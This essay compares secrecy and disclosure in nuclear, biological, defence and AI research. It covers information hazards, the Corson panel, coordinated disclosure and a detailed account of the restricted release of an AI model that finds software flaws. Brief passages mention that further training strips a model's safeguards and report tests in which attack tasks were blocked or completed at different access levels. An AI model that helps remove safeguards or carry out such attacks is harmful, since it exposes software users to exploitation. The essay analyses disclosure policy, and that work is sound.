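# Secrecy and transparency in high-stakes research: lessons for AI from nuclear, biological and defence research

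## What research organisations hide, what they disclose, and to whom

Secrecy in research means deliberately keeping information from people who would otherwise learn it, whether by choice, contract or law. Transparency means making information available to a stated audience. Organisations that do dangerous research usually practise both at once. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid its main laboratory in the desert, but three days after the bombing of Nagasaki it published an account of its work, the Smyth Report. The report described how to separate uranium isotopes, build reactors and make plutonium, but left out implosion, the technique that made the plutonium bomb work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, expected his scientists to disperse and talk after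 the war, so he wanted the report to draw a hard line between what they could safely say and what would expose them to prosecution.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, now make their own decisions about what to keep secret and what to disclose. Asking what sort of information an organisation hides, and from whom, helps to compare these decisions with those of physicists, biologists and defence researchers.

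### Four kinds of information, three audiences

Research results are discoveries, methods, data and designs. In AI they include a model's architecture, its training recipe and its weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model. Security details cover how an organisation protects its work and where that protection is weak. Accidents and safety findings include mishaps, near misses and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour. An organisation's own decisions include what it chose to build, how much of it, and why it judged a release acceptable.

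The case for secrecy differs for research results, security flaws, safety findings and decisions. Someone who learns a research result may be able to repeat it. Someone who learns of a security flaw can exploit it until it is fixed, so the usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix the flaw before telling the public. Safety findings mostly help people avoid harm, although a detailed account of a failure can also show people how to cause one. Knowing about a decision seldom helps anyone build a weapon, but it exposes the people who made the decision to criticism, so an organisation has a motive to keep it secret even when disclosure would not endanger the public.

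Research organisations can disclose information to the public, to other researchers, and to overseers, meaning people with authority to check the organisation, such as a regulator, a legislature or a board of directors. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, treats sharing as a series of choices about what to release, to whom and when. In one of its examples, scientists who discovered a new strain of a highly lethal nerve toxin in 2012 left its genetic sequence out of their first paper but gave it to colleagues so that work on an antitoxin could begin. Computer-security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, which marks information white (anyone may have it), green (closely trusted people), amber (those who need to know) or red (nobody beyond the recipient). OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages over nine months in 2019, smallest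 version first, so that it could watch for misuse. Wasil and colleagues also point out that an organisation can later publish what it has withheld but cannot take back what it has published.

Research organisations may also withhold from overseers and colleagues what they hide from the public. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that after the Second World War the US military guarded the number of its atomic bombs so closely that its own staff officers drew up war plans without knowing how many there were.

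### Information hazards and dual-use research

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined "information hazard", the usual term for the danger that can justify withholding information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors, although they can also do harm.

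Bostrom distinguishes several ways information can cause harm. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. A general idea, such as using fission to make a bomb, can also be hazardous, because a well-prepared reader can work out the details alone. Even knowing only that something is possible can be enough. Ord notes that the Soviet Union enlarged its atomic programme immediately after Hiroshima, since governments no longer had to fear that the money would be wasted. Bostrom's third case, the attention hazard, concerns material already in print. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points to the most potent ones shortens the search.

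Hiding information can draw attention to it. In 1940 Soviet observers concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists began to disappear from the journals. The first release of the Smyth Report contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, a problem the Americans had meant to keep secret, and the second release omitted it. Soviet readers later compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and the omission alerted them to the problem's importance.

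Bostrom catalogues information hazards but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of knowledge. Calling something an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it. One hazard he lists, a rival firm obtaining a company's intellectual property, may hurt only that company.

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. A study of how a virus spreads may help one reader design a vaccine and another design a weapon. An information hazard is a risk from spreading information, whether or not that information comes from research. The location of a weapons store, for example, is hazardous to reveal but isn't research. US policy on biology made "dual use research of concern" an official term. The 2024 policy under that name has since been replaced by the *United States Government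 Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which denies federal money to the riskiest work without commensurate benefits, including dangerous gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities.

### What AI developers publish and withhold

AI research developed with a custom of open papers and shared code, which the leading companies have partly abandoned. Anthropic said in 2023 that it rarely published work on AI capabilities, to avoid speeding up progress. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, from the same year, omitted the model's size, architecture, hardware and training data, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Outsiders cannot tell how much the omissions were meant to protect the company and how much to protect the public.

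The most systematic measurement of what companies tell the public is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models. Its researchers scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, against 100 indicators. The mean score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 but up from 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Part of the fall came from changes to the scoring, since the researchers had rewritten the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. The accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives some of their excuses, none of which concerned danger. One company did not regard itself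 as an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency unsuitable for a firm that sells to enterprises, and another said it was too busy.

Training data remains among the subjects companies disclose least about. Six of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that developers of frontier models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, the standard tests for qualities such as fairness and safety.

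Organisations that don't publish their findings may still share them with overseers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the documents in which AI companies set out how they will handle dangerous capabilities, and scored what each company commits to sharing from its tests. Anthropic scored highest, at 77%, with commitments to share information with the public, government, staff and its board. Google DeepMind scored 43%. It "aims" to inform government authorities if a model crosses a critical threshold and poses a material risk to public safety, but does not commit to publishing the results. The scores do not measure whether companies keep their commitments.

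An organisation can thus be open about one kind of information and closed about another, as the table shows.

| Organisation | More open about | More closed about | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic programme, 1945–47 | Research results: reactors, isotope separation, plutonium production | Its own decisions: how many bombs it held | Ord; Zaidi and Dafoe |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Its own decisions: a promise to publish the factors behind major releases | Research results: model size and architecture | *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*; Stanford CRFM |
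| DeepSeek and Alibaba, 2025 | Research results: model weights that anyone can download | Most other subjects in the Index (scores of 32 and 26) | Stanford CRFM |

Developers that release their models' weights scored better on average than those that do not, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which release theirs, all finished in the bottom half. The last row matters because people often assume that "open" models are transparent.

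### Arguing from historical cases

Wasil and colleagues turned to biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology because experts in those fields had debated the benefits and harms of sharing for years. Defence research is relevant because governments expect AI to bring strategic advantage. The nuclear analogy is especially common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI.

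The works fall into four groups. Some cover the early years, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Others cover arms races and deterrence. A third group covers institutions and treaties, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them. The rest cover domestic regulation of nuclear power, including rules on liability and incident reporting.

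Studies of the early years of nuclear research disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace examined the physicist Leo Szilard, who tried to persuade his colleagues to stop publishing on fission. MIRI, which commissioned the study, writes in its summary, *New report* (2015), that Szilard kept many sensitive results out of print and probably slowed the German bomb project. The delay may have made little difference, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

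Ord is more doubtful that secrets last. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages on the British and American work, which by a common estimate saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Ord expects that even an AI company with security as tight as that of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory would lose its key ideas within roughly two months to two years of each breakthrough. A developer that plans to build powerful AI first and make it safe just before finishing would then have almost no lead to use for safety work. Ord acknowledges the counterargument that only the Soviet Union spied so well, and that it had help from foreign communists, which future spies may lack. His history also includes cases where secrecy worked, such as Szilard's suppression of Enrico Fermi's results on graphite.

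Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy damaged the government that practised it, because it let Groves win arguments by pointing to his opponents' ignorance and stifled scientists who rightly expected a Soviet bomb within a few years. They acknowledge that secrecy sometimes helps cooperation by letting leaders make conciliatory gestures that a hostile public would punish.

All three studies may be right, because they address different questions. Grace examines whether withholding information slowed a rival, Ord considers how long a lead can last, and Zaidi and Dafoe look at how secrecy affects the quality of decisions. A secrecy policy may delay a rival, fail to stop it from eventually catching up, and leave the government that adopted the policy badly informed.

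Such cases provide limited evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe describe their episode as a single observation, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people reacted to information and formed beliefs than from how the episode ended. Ord is somewhat more hopeful, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb and their efforts can be compared. But the five programmes took place during the same war and relied on the same physics, so they provide much less evidence than five independent trials would. Historians have also written far more about the American side than the Soviet one, and secrets that were successfully kept may have left little for them to find.

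The lessons for AI also depend on the choice of case. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear domain and make recommendations for AI, so most of their authors had already found the comparison worth making. The review is therefore a good guide to how people use the nuclear analogy, but a poor test of whether another analogy would serve better. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, prefer lessons from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, and cite a Cambridge list of 55 analogies for AI. Even within nuclear history, the lesson depends on the episode. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that international control is hopeless, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty, two decades later, suggests that it can work once the great powers see a common interest in it.

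Hatz defends the analogy by arguing that much of its value does not depend on close resemblance. It supplies concepts and warnings of what fails, and it makes ambitious proposals thinkable. That seems right for warnings about secrecy, since a case can show how a mechanism works and how it broke down, though not how often the same thing will happen elsewhere. Ord compares the bomb's history to another traveller's account of a journey in a nearby land, rather than a map.

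### How AI differs from the bomb

The clearest difference is that private companies lead in AI, whereas states controlled and paid for nuclear technology in its first decades. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. A company that withholds a result may be protecting the public, its market position or both, and it answers to investors as well as to the law.

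Copying software also costs almost nothing. A stolen bomb design left most of the work undone. Scientific research made up only 8% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while separating uranium isotopes took about 60%. Soviet spies had very detailed information on the implosion bomb by October 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its first bomb until 1949, partly because it was short of uranium. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product. Running it still takes computer chips, and training a new one takes a great many, which is why several of the works in Hatz's review propose controls on chips instead of knowledge. But nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can easily remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further.

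No single state programme contains all AI research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes lightly regulated private development as close to the current situation, and a US national project as one possible future. Without such a project, nobody can decide what all researchers may disclose, as General Leslie Groves did for the Manhattan Project, and one developer's silence achieves little if another publishes the same result. In this respect, today's companies are less like Los Alamos than like the physicists of 1939, who worked in competing laboratories in several countries under no common authority.

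## When withholding a result is justified

Laboratories with no common authority need a shared test for which results to withhold, or each will follow its own interests. American scientists worked out such a test in 1982, during a dispute over university research. Senior officials in the Reagan administration feared that American science was helping the Soviet Union build weapons, and they wanted tighter controls, including on papers and scientific meetings. The Defense Department and several scientific bodies sponsored a study of the problem by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

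### The Corson panel

The study's panel became known by the name of its chairman, Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), drew on secret evidence as well as open testimony. The panel's 19 members included a former director of the National Security Agency and a former under secretary of defense. According to the National Academies, the intelligence agencies gave three secret briefings to the panel and two more to the six members with the highest clearance.

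The panel agreed that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union and that some of the losses had damaged national security. But in the serious cases it examined, it saw no documented example of open scientific communication directly causing the loss. The Soviet Union had gained more through legal equipment purchases, espionage, illegal trade and resale by third parties. The National Academies concluded that universities and open communication were the source of "very little" of the problem.

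The finding is about relative size. The panel accepted that American basic research had strengthened Soviet science, and warned that a lack of documented cases did not prove a lack of Soviet interest. A smuggled machine also leaves better evidence than a paper that gave a Soviet engineer an idea.

The panel's explanation was partly that published science is seldom enough to build anything. It distinguished scientific results from know-how, the practical recipe for making a product work, which people mostly learn by working beside those who already have it. It therefore worried more about a foreign visitor who spent months on a project than about one who read the project's papers. This argument applies poorly to AI, where copied weights already contain much of the know-how.

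The panel recommended that the government leave every area of university research unrestricted unless the technology involved met all four of these criteria:

1. The field is moving fast, and little time passes between basic science and practical use.
2. The technology has identifiable, direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Acquiring it would give the Soviet Union a significant military advantage in the near term.
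4. The United States is the only source, or any other possible source is a friendly country that guards the technology equally well.

Most research did not qualify for control because a technology had to meet all four criteria. Work on monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made copies of a single antibody) was moving quickly, but the panel saw no way it could produce a significant military advance. Aerodynamics had obvious military importance but was too mature to give the Soviet Union a quick advantage. The panel's main example of a field that might qualify was part of microelectronics.

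Even then, the panel did not always want secrecy. It said the government should consider classifying research that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time. For a small grey area of research that fell short of that, a contract could bar citizens of named countries from working on the project, or give the funding agency 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. The university would keep the right to publish. The panel also wanted the government to regularly count the restrictions it imposed.

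For AI, the fourth criterion is the hardest to meet because several companies build frontier models and some developers release their weights. A training method known to only one company could meet the criterion, but only until a less careful competitor discovers the method too. The panel was also writing for universities, which had never broadly controlled access, and it did not study companies' commercial secrets. Its criteria can help judge whether a company's silence serves national security, but they don't cover what the company owes the public.

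### NSDD-189 and its exception

President Reagan cited the Corson study in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The directive covers federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The definition excludes industrial development and proprietary research.

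Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government classifies the information, which means formally marking it as secret, with legal penalties for disclosing it. The funding agency must decide whether to classify the research before it awards a grant or contract, and must periodically review its awards. This rule is attractive because it is clear. An official who is uneasy about a paper has to classify the work or let it appear, and the researcher usually knows from the start which rules apply.

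The directive had no equivalent of the panel's grey area, but it did have an exception. Its last sentence prohibits restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called this a loophole. The memorandum that accompanied the directive to Cabinet officers stressed that agencies could still use existing laws to control unclassified information, and did not mention any need for caution or openness. Harold Relyea, a historian of these controls whom the Federation of American Scientists cites, also thought the directive reflected the Corson report imperfectly.

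Shea (2003) explains in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for Congress, that export-control regulations exempt fundamental research, but that a project loses the exemption if someone reviews its results for sensitive information before publication. A university that accepted the Corson panel's 60-day review might therefore have brought its work under export control. Shea also doubted that classification would suit fields with no tradition of it, such as molecular biology, where reviewers later struggled with two papers on bird flu.

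NSDD-189 gives little guidance on frontier AI, since most of that work is proprietary research that companies fund themselves.

### The case against hidden designs

The Corson criteria cover what an adversary would gain from a result but not what defenders would gain, which is a central question for computer-security researchers. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, writing on military cryptography, argued that a secure system should not depend on a secret design and should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put it more bluntly: "The enemy knows the system being used". Relying on hidden designs came to be called, disparagingly, "security by obscurity".

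Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, accept that obscurity can help protect a system that is already well defended, because an attacker must first work out its design. They object to making obscurity the main defence. A designer who relies on it may neglect weaknesses that an attacker can find anyway, and outsiders who cannot study the system cannot report its flaws. Those flaws are the source of the danger, and they exist whether or not anyone has described an attack on them. Publication also teaches other designers what to avoid.

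The benefits of openness depend on people checking and correcting what is published. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and developers promptly fix any flaws that turn up.

Kerckhoffs wrote about systems that their owners want to protect. His argument supports letting outsiders examine an AI company's safeguards. It is a much weaker argument for publishing a method of making a pathogen, because the publication would give readers the means to make a weapon.

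### Where publication helps defenders

AI researchers ran into this difference in 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Critics of the staged release borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that withholding the original was futile.

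Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether those arguments still hold outside computer security. Their answer depends partly on whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication and whether they could use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers skilled enough to apply a result but unable to discover it themselves. The answer also depends on whether defenders already know of the danger, whether a good defence exists, and how much it costs to put that defence in place everywhere.

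Software flaws score well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw on their own. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which are useful, and to change locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

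Some pathogens have no vaccine, so a paper on how to make one of these pathogens may help attackers without advancing a cure. Nuclear research favours attackers even more. Shevlane and Dafoe imagine someone publishing methods of uranium enrichment in the 1960s. This would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, but it would not have helped either country build better shelters.

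Shevlane and Dafoe place much of AI nearer to locks, whose flaws are hard to fix, than to software, because AI can exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used an artificial voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Detection offers only limited protection. When the developers of Grover, a model that wrote fake news, filtered its articles through their own detector, the articles that got through were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

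They consider only how publication affects deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of open science, so a result could fail their test and still be worth publishing. Their conclusion also fits some kinds of AI misuse better than others. If an AI model breaks into computers, people can patch the software it attacks, so the arguments from computer security partly apply.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse for publishing that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons that way, none holds back, so the two advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible advice for a profession, but if only one company follows it, that company gives up the benefits of publishing while its competitors keep them.

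### An illustrative calculation

A simple model can combine the time needed for a fix with the chance of independent discovery. Suppose defenders need F months to fix a weakness once they know of it, and rivals (anyone who would exploit it) discover it independently at a constant rate of r per month. If the finder publishes at once, rivals can exploit the weakness for the full F months.

If the finder tells only the defenders, exposure begins when rivals make their own discovery. The probability that they have done so by month t is 1 − e^(−rt). Adding up that probability over the months from 0 to F gives the expected exposure:

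F − (1 − e^(−rF))/r

If a fix takes six months (F = 6) and rivals need 12 months on average to make such a discovery (r = 1/12), they have a 39% chance of finding the weakness before the fix is ready. The expected exposure, meaning the time rivals know about the weakness before it is fixed, is about 1.3 months. If rivals need only two months on average (r = 1/2), the chance rises to 95% and the expected exposure to 4.1 months. Publishing at once leaves the weakness exposed for six months in either case. Withholding the result therefore shortens expected exposure by 4.7 months when rivals are slow, but by only 1.9 months when they are fast.

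Withholding is always better here because the model assumes that publication does not speed up the fix. But outsiders may find a remedy that the defenders missed, and users who know of a danger can switch off the affected system. Publication would be the better choice only if it cut the repair time from six months to less than 1.3 months with slow rivals, or to less than 4.1 months with fast ones.

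Theft and leaks make secrecy less effective. If they reveal the weakness at a rate of 1/12 per month, in addition to independent discovery at the same rate, the expected exposure rises from 1.3 months to 2.2. Telling more defenders may speed up the repair, but it also gives thieves more targets.

When a result has no fix, F has no end. Withholding the result can only postpone the exposure, by an average of 12 months against the slow rivals and two months against the fast ones. The delay may still be worthwhile if people use it to prepare. The model also treats every month of exposure as equally harmful, although one capable attacker may do more damage in a week than many clumsy ones do in a year.

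Finally, F is not really fixed. A software maker that expects a flaw to remain secret has less reason to hurry.

### Coordinated disclosure

Coordinated disclosure deals with that last problem by setting a deadline, usually 90 days in the software industry. The finder tells whoever can repair the flaw, then publishes once a patch appears or the deadline passes. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything immediately.

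The largest recent trial of this approach began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described thousands of serious flaws that the model had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could search their own systems for flaws.

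Anthropic was thus withholding both the details of individual flaws and the model that found them. The details can be released once the flaws are patched, but there is no equivalent point for releasing the model, because a model that can find and exploit one flaw can go on to the next.

For many unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the text of a report. The hash does not reveal the text, but once the company publishes the report, anyone can check that the two match. Outsiders can then confirm that Anthropic had the finding by the date it published the hash, though not that the finding was important.

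#### Was the model dangerous enough to withhold?

Commentators disagreed about Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers. The developer Simon Willison accepted the company's reasoning the day it was announced, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the launch "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also considered it a big problem that Anthropic withheld details and expected people to trust it.

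Independent tests support part of each view. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more capable than its predecessors and significantly better at simulated attacks that require many steps. But Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, assessed the model's ability to find software flaws separately from its ability to exploit them. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measured exploitation, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but spending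 on the search had also surged. Mythos gave the maintainers of curl one minor flaw and four false alarms, though curl is heavily audited software that other AI scanners had already checked.

If older models could find many of the same flaws, keeping those flaws secret gained little time. Restricting the model still denied attackers an unusual ability to turn flaws into working attacks. Epoch AI estimates that this advantage would have lasted about seven months before the general trend in AI capabilities caught up.

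#### Did defenders use the time?

Finding flaws proved much faster than fixing them. Anthropic said that by 22 May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws it had reported to open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The company noted that most of the 90-day period remained, but acknowledged that it was adding to the burden on already overworked maintainers.

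VulnCheck, a security company, called Glasswing a "staggering failure" in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), because Anthropic's public ledger marked only 217 of 37,966 findings as fixed. Most of those findings were candidates that no outside firm had reviewed. Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) shows a better result for the same date, 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Cornelißen compared the two accounts in *Glasswing* (2026) and judged that part of VulnCheck's criticism held but part of it misread the figures.

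VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could credit to Anthropic, and took this as evidence against the claims of danger. But a low number would also be expected if the secrecy had worked, so it does not settle the argument.

The partners' own repairs are harder to judge. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), Anthropic surveyed some of the partners and counted at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project between April and July. Cornelißen notes that the public ledger omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products. Outsiders therefore cannot check the 129,000 figure, the largest claim made for the project.

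#### Shorter deadlines and wider access

Independent discovery of the same flaws seems to be speeding up. VulnCheck counted two duplicates in the ledger in September and more than 1,650 in November, which it attributes to other people finding a flaw while the report is pending. Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so the jump may partly reflect when it recorded the duplicates. Moussouris (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, expects more cases in which many organisations must coordinate a single disclosure, as AI tools search the same widely used code.

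Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's target deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws of critical or high severity and to 45 for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days. The target is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. After a patch appears, the company will generally wait 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch.

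When r is high in the calculation above, withholding a flaw protects users less, which favours a shorter deadline. But a deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it. If an overworked volunteer needs 60 days to fix a serious flaw, publication on day 30 leaves users exposed for a month. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. Whether maintainers can meet the deadlines will depend largely on whether Anthropic keeps that promise.

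The group of defenders has also grown. In May, Tech Brew reported, Anthropic relaxed the confidentiality agreements that partners had at first requested, so that partners could share important findings. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that financial regulators had been pressing for this in private. In June the company added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop.

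In October Anthropic replaced the single restricted group with three levels of access for vetted security professionals. The Hacker News reports a test of 50 simulated attack tasks on another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. For users outside the scheme, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks for users approved for defensive work and none for users approved to test systems by attacking them. With this last level of access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. At that level, protection depends on Anthropic having approved the right people.

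## How nuclear physics became secret, first by agreement and then by law

Coordinated disclosure depends on someone being able to fix the weakness. The physicists who studied uranium in 1939 had nobody to notify, because there is no fix for a new kind of explosive. They had to choose between publishing and keeping quiet while war approached and governments paid little attention.

### Szilard's plan of 1939

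In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed that a neutron can split the nucleus of a uranium atom. This process, fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each fission also releases enough neutrons to split more nuclei, the process sustains itself in a chain reaction. In early 1939 nobody knew whether uranium could support one.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* traces his campaign for secrecy through letters, cables and interviews. By 1935 Szilard had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they found scientific secrecy alien.

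In January 1939 Szilard approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction, and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down. Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would work and take precautions. Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, quotes Szilard's recollection that he and Fermi rarely disagreed about science but disagreed from the start about "principles of action".

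On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was investigating the same question. He warned of extremely dangerous bombs but made no request, saying only that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published evidence that fission releases neutrons.

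The Columbia group had just found the same thing. It sent its papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's wish and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper reached New York, he thought there was no secret left to protect. Szilard answered that the French had not yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible.

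Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, and the journals would record the date but delay printing. Meanwhile, the physicists would circulate their manuscripts among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Recording the date would protect priority, the credit for finding a result first.

The plan won wide support within a few days. Two prominent British physicists backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A fission group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion and thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to hide important results from military experts. He nevertheless drafted a letter asking his institute to delay publication. The plan now needed little more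 than French agreement.

### Joliot's refusal

Joliot's team replied in early April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". After another exchange of cables, Joliot decided to publish.

Weart gives several reasons why Joliot and his colleagues rejected the pact. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The group expected reactors long before bombs, and might have had trouble raising money for reactor work if others published first. They also doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. A letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them. Finally, they did not believe that papers circulating privately in four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets.

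A misunderstanding over press reports made matters worse. An American news agency had reported in February that the Washington group had seen neutrons from uranium. These neutrons appeared seconds after fission and could not sustain a chain reaction, but a later release wrongly described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one. To the French, the Americans seemed to be asking for silence while the American press published the results and gave Americans the credit.

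Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, says instead that the refusal was "apparently" due to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's account is better supported, since the French cable itself cites the news release.

George Pegram, the senior physicist whom the Columbia group had asked to settle the dispute, then decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published too. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. The French paper helped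 start official research in both countries.

Weart believes that the plan nearly succeeded. Only two groups, in New York and Paris, were then doing the crucial experiment, so few people had to agree, but either group could wreck the plan. Success would probably have brought delay rather than lasting secrecy. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, researchers at RAND concluded from papers of 1939 and 1940 that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as any in the world. Soviet physicists had reached their own estimate of two to four neutrons.

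### Breit's committee

After war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American scientists kept publishing for most of another year. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to act, and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. The government would not act, and at a committee meeting in April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

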